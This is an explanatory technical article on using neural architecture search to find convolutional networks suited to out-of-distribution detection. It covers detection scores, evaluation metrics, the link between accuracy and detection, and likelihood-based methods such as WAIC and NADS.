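# Neural architecture search for out-of-distribution detection in convolutional networks

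## What does it mean to search for a network that detects unfamiliar inputs?

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose a neural network's layout from a defined set of candidates. Engineers usually use it to find networks that classify accurately. A small body of research instead uses it to find convolutional networks, a standard type for images, whose outputs can be used to detect when a picture belongs to none of the training classes. The two central studies are NADS (2020), which searches with familiar images only, and DCSOD (2024), which scores candidates on real unfamiliar ones.

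Classifiers need a warning for unfamiliar inputs because they cannot answer "none of these". The last layer of a network gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attributed much of this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

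Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. In a typical experiment, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and test it on a mix of CIFAR-10 test images and pictures from elsewhere, such as the house numbers in the SVHN dataset. The difficulty depends on how closely the outside pictures resemble the training classes. Random noise is far-OOD because it is unlike any training class. A pickup truck from the related dataset CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, which has a class for trucks but none for pickups.

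A detector needs a familiarity score and a threshold below which it rejects the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the winning class. MSP works better than the 91% probability given to noise would suggest. Most real digits received even higher probabilities, so the ordering was informative even though the values were misleading as measures of confidence.

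### Measuring a detector

The most common measure, AUROC, depends only on that ordering. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 89%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for the digit network with random noise as the OOD input.

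FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of three familiar images means accepting all three. The threshold therefore falls to 0.6, and the detector also accepts the unfamiliar image at 0.7, which makes the FPR95 one in three. AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. For a CIFAR-10 network scored by MSP, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports an average AUROC of 90.9% over six unfamiliar datasets, which looks good, but an average FPR95 of 51%.

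### Other scores, and a way of training

Most later scores take an already trained network and use its outputs differently. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before the softmax. It also shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that with a temperature of 1,000, the outputs all sit close to one divided by the number of classes. They are then meaningless as probabilities but still separate the two groups well. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. However,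 Liang and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset, and a deployed system seldom has samples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. They do report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes its logits, instead of its probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. For an image with features f, the squared distance to a class is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and the familiarity score is minus the smallest such distance. Because of the covariance term, a difference counts for more in directions where the features of training images vary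 little. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and house numbers as unfamiliar data, MSP wrongly accepted 67.5% of the house numbers at the 95% setting, ODIN 13.5%, and the plain distance 45.5%. The distance did better than ODIN only after two additions. A pixel nudge like ODIN's reduced its rate to 7.7%, and a weighted sum of distances from several layers then reduced it to 3.6%.

Liu and colleagues compute an energy score from the logits, E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)), where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i (the formula also allows a temperature, set to 1 here). Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit, so MSP in effect cancels out the size of that logit, which tends to be large for familiar images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number get softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Replacing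 MSP with energy reduced average FPR95 over the six datasets from 51% to 33%. On one of them, a collection of textures, energy improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. An algorithm that picks the best of several candidates could therefore pick a different one depending on which measure it optimises.

Outlier exposure changes how the classifier is trained rather than how inputs are scored. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add training images that belong to none of the classifier's classes and penalize the classifier when its probabilities on them deviate from uniform. These images come from different datasets than the anomalies in the final test. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of MSP from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With gains this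 large, comparing two architectures is risky unless both were trained the same way.

No OOD detection score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores across networks, training methods and datasets. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less like the training data. A claim that one architecture detects unfamiliar inputs better than another is therefore incomplete without the score used to compare them.

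### Convolution, skip connections and dense connections

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps, until the last layer produces the logits. In the simplest design, each layer receives only the output of the one before it.

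A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more later layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes the best-known version, the ResNet, in which a block of layers F turns its input x into F(x) + x. The shortcut adds no weights. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a full description of DenseNet, in which each layer in a dense block receives the feature maps of every earlier layer in the block, joined side by side instead of added. A block of L layers has L(L+1)/2 connections, so five layers have 15, compared with 5 in a plain chain. The inputs grow with depth. If a block starts with 16 feature maps and each layer adds 12, the fourth layer receives 16 + 3 × 12 = 52. Transition layers between blocks shrink the maps.

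Huang and colleagues argue that adding feature maps can cancel out useful features, because two numbers can't be recovered from their sum, whereas joining the maps keeps each one intact. They were aiming for accuracy with fewer weights, but dense wiring may also help detection because it passes early features on to later layers. Lee and colleagues found that distances computed at earlier blocks of a DenseNet often separated unfamiliar images better than distances at the final features. They saw similar trends in ResNets, however, so this finding doesn't show whether dense wiring helps.

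### The parts of an architecture search

Every architecture search has a search space, which is the set of architectures the algorithm may choose from; a search signal, which is the quantity used to compare them; and a search method, which determines which candidates to try. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, use nearly the same division. They also show how one space can hold all the wirings just described, by making each layer's input a function of all earlier outputs and searching over that function. If the function returns only the latest output, the network is a plain chain. If it adds an earlier output to the latest one, the network is a ResNet, and if it concatenates all of them, the network is a DenseNet.

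Common search spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰, according to White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*. Many searches reduce the number of candidates by designing a small module, or cell, and stacking copies of it in a fixed frame, which means that people have chosen much of the architecture before the search begins. The popular DARTS space contains 10¹⁸ architectures, but they perform so similarly that elaborate search methods do only slightly better than picking one at random.

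Four search methods matter for what follows:

- Random search trains candidates drawn at random and keeps the best; a hundred draws will, on average, reach about the top 1% of the space.
- Evolution keeps a population of architectures, copies good ones with small changes such as an added layer or skip connection, and discards the weak or the old.
- Gradient-based search, as in *DARTS* (2018), runs a weighted blend of all candidate operations at each connection, adjusts the blend by gradient descent to lower the error on validation data, and finally keeps the operation with the largest weight.
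- A neural predictor is a small model that learns from some trained candidates to estimate a candidate's score from a description of its architecture, typically a table of connections and a list of operations, so that the search need not train every candidate.

Random search is a stronger baseline than it seems. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues recount, it reached about 4% test error on CIFAR-10, while evolution and reinforcement learning each reached about 3.5%. A search for good detectors should therefore have to beat both randomly chosen networks from its own search space and well-known networks from outside it.

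Researchers developed the other methods to reduce computation, because early searches trained thousands of networks from scratch and sometimes used thousands of GPU-days. Gradient-based searches instead train a supernet, one large network that contains all the candidates and shares weights among them. This approach assumes that candidates rank in roughly the same order inside the supernet as they would after separate training, which researchers still dispute. White and colleagues also report that gradient-based searches tend to favour skip connections over other operations, perhaps because skip connections help the supernet train. If such a search returns a network full of skip connections, this may be partly due to the search method.

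### Why accuracy may be the wrong signal

White and colleagues define the standard goal of architecture search as finding the architecture with the highest validation accuracy. Validation images normally come from the same source as the training images, so they include no unfamiliar ones. Accuracy also depends only on whether the largest logit belongs to the right class, while MSP and energy depend on the sizes of the logits. Two networks that choose the same class for every familiar image would have equal accuracy, even if only one of them gave house numbers noticeably smaller logits than cats, so a search guided by accuracy would not favor that network.

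For example, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more feature maps per layer) on CIFAR-10 and tested both on several kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Measure, in % (lower is better) | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error on CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs, MSP | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| FPR95 on the same photographs, ODIN | 4.3 | 23.4 |
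| FPR95 on uniform random noise, MSP | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| FPR95 on the same noise, ODIN | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The less accurate network was better at detecting photographs, slightly under MSP and by a wide margin under ODIN, so choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse network for that task. The more accurate network was better at detecting noise under MSP. The two networks differ in depth, width and wiring, so the table doesn't show which design feature caused these differences. Accuracy and detection may still improve together across a larger set of networks.

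A search that uses a detection measure such as AUROC instead of accuracy needs unfamiliar images to compute it. An architecture chosen for rejecting one kind of unfamiliar image may do worse on another. Searches for detectors differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Detection is not generalisation

OOD generalisation has a different aim from OOD detection. Bai (2022), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describes it as learning from several related training environments and then extending to unseen ones. The classes stay the same when the circumstances change, so a network trained on photographs of dogs should still classify a sketch of a dog as "dog", whereas a detector that treats sketches as foreign to its training data should reject it.

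The similarly named *NAS-OoD* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2021) searches for networks that generalise to unfamiliar inputs. Bai, Ye and colleagues argue that a standard search overfits the training distribution because its validation images are split off from the training set, so they use synthetic images instead. A generator network alters training images to raise the loss of the candidate architectures, while a gradient-based search adjusts the architecture to lower the loss on the altered images. Auxiliary penalties keep each altered image in its original class. On NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles in changing surroundings, the resulting networks averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for randomly sampled architectures, 79.6% for DARTS and 83.6% for the best of the ordinary searches tested. Searching improved accuracy considerably over random sampling, but the synthetic images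 probably account for about 1.5 percentage points of that gain.

All of these figures are classification accuracies. None of the tests, which also covered artistic styles and fingerprint sensors, required a network to reject an input. Bai and colleagues observe that their architectures contain more skip connections than random ones. However, their search was gradient-based, and White and colleagues describe a bias towards skip connections in such searches. Even without that bias, the finding would not carry over to detection. OOD detection and OOD generalisation can even conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster towards a single point in a well-trained network. Stronger collapse improved OOD detection but harmed OOD generalisation.

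## Is the most accurate network also the best detector?

If the most accurate network were also the best detector, a search for accuracy would be enough. Of the two networks that Liang and colleagues compared, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, the more accurate one was worse at detecting photographs, but two networks can't establish a trend. Larger comparisons usually report the correlation between accuracy and AUROC as a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the two rankings agree. A search has to choose among the best few networks, and their order can be unclear even when either correlation is high across a wide range of networks.

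### Evidence for a link

Some of the best evidence comes from open-set recognition, a task very close to near-OOD detection. Researchers train a network on some of a dataset's classes and test whether it can separate images of those classes from images of the classes they held back. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at this, even though a very accurate classifier might have learned only the features that distinguish its own classes. They trained one small convolutional network on several standard benchmarks with three different methods, and measured a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. This is weak evidence about architecture, since they used the same one throughout. The correlation also combines results from benchmarks as different as handwritten digits and Tiny ImageNet, so part of it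 is probably due to some datasets being easier for both classification and detection.

In their second experiment, Vaze and colleagues varied the architecture. They tested published networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These included the convolutional families VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet and two designs without convolutions. From a larger version of ImageNet, they picked 1,000 unseen classes that resemble the training classes (the hard set) and 1,000 that resemble them less (the easy set). Across all the networks, the correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. The vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention instead of convolution, did not fit the trend. Its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen classes, which probably helped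 it.

They then tried to improve detection by improving accuracy. Longer training, stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and combining several networks each raised both accuracy and AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. With better training and the largest logit as the score instead of MSP, a plain classifier set new records on four of the six standard benchmarks, ahead of methods built for the task. Most of these gains came from training a fixed network better, so they don't show that an architecture which raises accuracy will also improve detection.

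### Why the two might rise together

Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the images to which it gives confidence p, it gets a share p right:

P(ŷ = y | f(x) = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where ŷ is the predicted class and y the true one. With unlimited training data, the usual training loss reaches its minimum at perfect calibration. If networks with lower test error come closer to that minimum, their low confidence should be a better sign of a likely mistake, and every answer to an image from an unknown class is a mistake. The last step is the weak one. The definition concerns only images from the training distribution and puts no limit on the confidence a network may give to anything else.

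Part of the link is simple arithmetic. The familiar images used to compute AUROC include those that the network misclassifies. Let a be the accuracy, C the AUROC against the familiar images that the network classifies correctly, and W the AUROC against those it gets wrong. Then

AUROC = a × C + (1 − a) × W.

MSP tends to be low for misclassified images, which makes them hard to tell from unfamiliar ones, so W is lower than C. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured both quantities on 56 differently trained copies of one network. For MSP, C was 90.7% and W was 67.7%. At those values, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases AUROC from 83.8% to 86.1%, even if the network gets no better at separating either correctly classified or misclassified images from unfamiliar ones. For GRAM, a score based on statistics of the features at many layers, C and W were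 both 89.7%, so the same rise in accuracy would not change AUROC.

This arithmetic explains only part of the link, because C and W also varied with accuracy in Krumpl and colleagues' experiments. But it does mean that a correlation measured with MSP partly reflects how MSP treats ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the problem by comparing unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the network classified correctly.

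### A test of 525 classifiers

The largest comparison is by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, mainly with MSP. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-21k, the larger database that ImageNet's 1,000 classes were drawn from. They first removed every class that overlapped with a training class. For instance, they removed "bear" because ImageNet has a class for brown bears, and "pool table" because its pictures usually contain pool balls, which belong to another class.

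A fixed set of test images can be unfair to particular networks. The makers of an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-O, chose its images because they were hard for ResNet-50 to detect, and ResNet-50 came last on it among the 525 networks. Galil and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each network. They ran the network on 150 images from each unfamiliar class and used its average confidence as the difficulty of that class. After sorting the classes by difficulty, they moved a window of 1,000 classes along the list and kept the groups at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100. They then tested the network on these eleven levels, from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), using 50 other images per class.

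Two networks are therefore tested on different images at the same level. Galil and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair at the hardest level. Suppose network A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest group than network B has on B's. A does at least as well on any other group as on its own hardest one, so A must also have a higher AUROC than B on B's hardest group. A mirrored argument covers the easiest level, but neither covers the nine levels in between.

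Galil and colleagues found that a network's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with its AUROC averaged over the difficulty levels, a higher correlation than for the other properties they examined, such as the number of weights. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8 and weaker at the two hardest levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43.

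If accuracy and AUROC followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that the more accurate of two randomly chosen networks is the better detector about 73% of the time. For correlations of 0.34 to 0.43, the figure would be only 62% to 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy is thus fairly good for telling strong networks from weak ones but poor for finding the best detector among the strong ones.

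Within that top fifth, a better guide was how well a network's confidence separated its correct answers from its errors, which had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77 with detection. This ability is quite different from accuracy. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), a forerunner of the study, illustrates the difference with two stock-market classifiers. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Only the second classifier's confidence helps decide which answers to reject. Across the 484 ImageNet networks in that paper, the ability to separate correct answers from errors had almost no overall correlation with accuracy. Within single families of networks, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some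 and negative in others.

### Deeper networks, and a network searched for accuracy

*Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCSOD, starts with a plot of accuracy against AUROC for ResNets with different numbers of layers. The more accurate networks did not consistently have higher AUROC. This seems to contradict the almost perfect correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets.

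The two results may differ because of the datasets. Fu and colleagues use the small CIFAR images, where a 110-layer ResNet reaches 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so depth has less room to improve accuracy than on ImageNet. They also report that AUROC varies far more than accuracy when they retrain the same network from different starting weights, which could change the ranking of a few similar networks. The plot is good evidence against relying on small differences in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a trend over larger ones.

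Network size doesn't reliably predict detection performance either. Galil and colleagues found that larger ResNets tended to be better detectors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79 between the number of weights and AUROC at the middle level of difficulty. For Res2Net, a related family, the correlation was −0.85, so larger networks tended to be worse. Many of the families they studied contain only a few networks, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

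The most direct test of an accuracy search appears as a baseline in Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues (2020), in *NADS*. Besides their own method, they ran a search modelled closely on DARTS, with classification accuracy on familiar images as its signal, and then used the resulting network as a detector with MSP. Their results allow a comparison with a hand-designed network that also used MSP:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, hand-designed (%) | AUROC, searched for accuracy (%) |
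|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 95.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 72.6 | 75.0 |

The network found by searching for accuracy was better on all four tests with house numbers as the familiar data, but on only two of the seven with CIFAR-10, so Ardywibowo and colleagues are too generous in describing it as an improvement. On scene photographs, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted at the 95% setting rose from 14.6% to 30.0%. On the hard pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the search made practically no difference.

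The results don't include either network's classification accuracy, so it is unclear how much accuracy the search gained, if any. They also compare only one searched architecture with one hand-designed one. Still, searching for accuracy did not reliably produce a better detector in this experiment, and the effect depended heavily on which unfamiliar images were used.

### The training recipe gets in the way

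Public collections of trained networks are poorly suited to studying architecture, because the networks also differ in how they were trained. One group may have trained its network for longer, on more data or with stronger augmentation than another. If that network is both more accurate and a better detector, its training may be responsible for both, and a correlation across the collection can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

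Distillation trains a network to imitate another network's output probabilities instead of learning only from the correct labels. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same training except for distillation, and the distilled ones were consistently better detectors. At most levels above 3, distillation helped more than any other training method they tested. A distilled network in a public collection can therefore make its architecture seem better when only its training was better.

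At the easier levels, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more than distillation. But the unfamiliar test classes also came from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained networks may have been trained on them. The same may be true of some of the vision transformers, which were the best detectors in the study. Transformers trained with other recipes performed much worse, even with a similar amount of training data, so attention alone can't explain the success of the best ones.

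Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with recipes that include different augmentations, adversarial training and pretraining without labels. They tested each network with 21 detection scores on eight unfamiliar datasets, which ranged from classes close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

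Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the ordinary ResNet-50 (76.2%), but not beyond it. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level, −0.08 from there upwards, and 0.04 over the whole range. Most of the networks in the lower range had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. With the size of the alterations set to zero, this training gave 75.9% accuracy and an average AUROC of 88.9%. With much larger alterations, accuracy fell to 56.2% and AUROC to about 74%. The positive correlation in the lower range thus comes largely from adversarial training, which reduces both accuracy and AUROC when the alterations are large.

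In the upper range of accuracy, some methods that raise accuracy further make detection harder, such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the largest logits into a narrower range, so the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The harm to detection was pronounced with the ReAct score, which clips unusually large feature values, and negligible with GRAM.

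The correlation of 0.04 is not directly comparable with the 0.65 of Galil and colleagues, because Krumpl and colleagues pooled the results of 21 scores, and differences between scores can hide a trend that holds for each of them. Their coefficients show that better training doesn't guarantee better detection. Because the study covers only one architecture, the coefficients can't show whether accuracy would rank different architectures correctly if all had the same training.

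### The match between features and score

Changing the score affects some networks much more than others. When Galil and colleagues replaced MSP with the largest logit, most networks got worse, but the best vision transformer improved by 10.6%. Krumpl and colleagues estimated the size of such effects with an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation. The particular pairing of trained network and score accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the score alone. Near-OOD images were hard for every pairing, and excluding them raised the pairing's share to 33%.

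Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied why a score suits some networks better than others. For each trained network, they computed eight measures of neural collapse, the clustering of each class's features. They then compared pairs of networks to see whether the ranking of the scores differed more when the features differed more. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70 across four groups of networks, and between 0.32 and 0.59 after they controlled for performance on the familiar data. The best score can therefore differ between networks that classify about equally well.

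They also used these measures to choose scores for networks they had not yet tested. A simple model fitted on VGG-13 networks picked a shortlist of scores for each of a set of ResNet-18s, without seeing any unfamiliar images. Compared with using the best single score for every network, using the best score on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% on near-OOD images and 80% on far-OOD ones. The method did not carry over to a set of 47 ImageNet networks, where it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. It also chooses a score for a given network, whereas a search has to find the network itself. A new architecture may change the features, and with them the score that works best, so a search that uses one fixed score may reject an architecture that would have been excellent with another.

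### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy is most useful as a coarse filter when the networks have similar training and MSP is the detection score. A network that classifies much worse than is usual for its dataset is unlikely to be a good detector, so a search can discard it before measuring detection. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between networks that all classify well, or between networks with very different training.

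An architecture search compares many layouts from one search space, all trained and scored in the same way, which these studies barely cover. Accuracy might predict detection better in this setting, because differences in training no longer obscure the effect of the layout, as they may have among the ResNets of Vaze and colleagues. It might also predict detection worse, because the architectures in a space such as that of DARTS are already so close in accuracy. A direct test is to train the most accurate architecture in the space in the same way as the one chosen for detection, and compare the two as detectors. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated training runs, searching for detection has gained nothing over searching for accuracy.

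## Can a search work with familiar data alone?

A search that uses no unfamiliar images can't become too specialised in rejecting one kind. Ardywibowo and colleagues take this approach in neural architecture distribution search (NADS), which looks for a set of generative models instead of a better classifier. These models learn what the training images look like without using labels, then estimate how probable a new image is, and the detector rejects improbable images. The detector runs alongside a classifier rather than inside it, although its models still consist largely of convolutional layers.

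### How a flow model scores an image

The models in NADS are normalizing flows. A flow is a reversible function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f to raise the likelihood of the familiar images, which is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the transformed image under a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal. The second term measures how much f stretches the space around x and keeps the total probability at 1. Suppose an image has a single value, 0.5, and f doubles its input. The normal density at 1 is 0.242, and f stretches the space by a factor of two, so the likelihood is 0.242 × 2 = 0.484.

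For an image with thousands of values, the determinant would normally be slow to compute. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the values into two groups and leaves the first unchanged. It also feeds the first group into a small convolutional network, which outputs a scale s and a shift t for each value v in the second group. The layer then replaces v with exp(s) · v + t. Because the first group is unchanged, s and t can be recomputed from the output to reverse the step, and the log determinant is the sum of the s values. The small network itself doesn't have to be reversible, so a search can change its layout freely.

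### Why likelihood alone fails

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one colour value of one pixel, so a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and house-number images averaged 2.39. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 colour values, so the log-likelihood of a house-number image was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of a familiar CIFAR-10 image.

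A detector that rejects the least likely images would therefore reject the wrong ones. In a similar experiment, *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported an AUROC of 7.5% for this pair, far worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of generative model. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead of CIFAR-10, it did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

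Plain backgrounds are one form of simplicity. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on pictures of clothing and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Pictures of digits have more black background than pictures of clothing, so the model gave them higher likelihoods.

Another explanation comes from high-dimensional geometry. Random draws from a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions nearly all lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where its natural logarithm is 1,536 higher than at that distance, but almost no draws land there. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that images of house numbers are like the centre, with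 a high density but a tiny chance of being drawn. This would explain why Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated images that looked like house numbers.

They therefore tested whether the average log-likelihood of a batch of images was unusually high or low. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test detected 42% of the house-number batches with two images per batch, and all of them with ten. But a detector usually has to judge images one at a time, and in some cases even large batches didn't help. Glow trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR images almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no test of likelihood alone could separate them.

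*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives the explanation most relevant to architecture search. A coupling layer raises the likelihood when its small network accurately predicts the second group of values from the first. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network can do this without information about what the picture contains. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of digits just as well.

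Kirichenko and colleagues also found that flows can separate two datasets when trained explicitly to do so. Ordinary training, however, leads to solutions that give most structured images a high likelihood. Architecture affects which solution training reaches. When they narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers of a flow trained on clothing, the flow became better at detecting digits. NADS searches over this part of the flow, so there is good reason to think such a search could help if it had the right signal.

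### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues proposed a signal that needs only familiar images for training. They train several generative models and subtract the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models.

The name stands for Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, a quantity from Bayesian statistics that corrects a model's fit to its training data. As a detection score, it is low for images on which the models disagree. Suppose four models assign these log-likelihoods to two images:

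| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Variance | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −100 | −101 | −99 | −100 | −100 | 0.5 | −100.5 |
| Image B | −90 | −110 | −95 | −105 | −100 | 62.5 | −162.5 |

Likelihood alone can't separate the images, but B has a much lower WAIC. If all four values for B were 40 higher, B would be the more likely image, but its WAIC of −122.5 would still be lower than A's. If they were 70 higher, its WAIC would be −92.5, which is higher than A's, and the detector would rate B as the more familiar image. WAIC corrects a misleading likelihood only if the values from different models vary enough.

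The amount of disagreement needed between models depends on the units, because multiplying the log-likelihoods by a factor multiplies their mean by that factor but their variance by its square. In natural logarithms, Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of about 2,300 per image between house numbers and CIFAR-10. If models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, closing this gap would require a standard deviation of about 48 on house numbers, or only 1% of a house number's log-likelihood. If the same values were divided by the 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation would have to be about half the log-likelihood. The same group of models can therefore be a good or bad detector depending on the units used.

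Using WAIC with five Glow models that differed only in their random starting weights, Choi and colleagues raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers from 7.5% to 100%. This puzzled them because, when they fitted ten normal distributions to samples from a single normal distribution, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like likelihood, so it should not be able to recognise an image that is too close to the centre. They attribute the success to the models disagreeing more about where house numbers lie than about where CIFAR-10 images lie. WAIC was no better than guessing at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, with an AUROC of 50.4%, whereas ODIN reached 84.2%.

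### How NADS searches

Ardywibowo and colleagues use different architectures instead of repeated training runs of one model. Their search learns a probability distribution over architectures rather than a single best one. The search signal is the average log-likelihood of the training images, minus the variance of that average across architectures drawn from the distribution. They reason that keeping the likelihoods of familiar images close together reduces overlap with the likelihoods of unfamiliar images.

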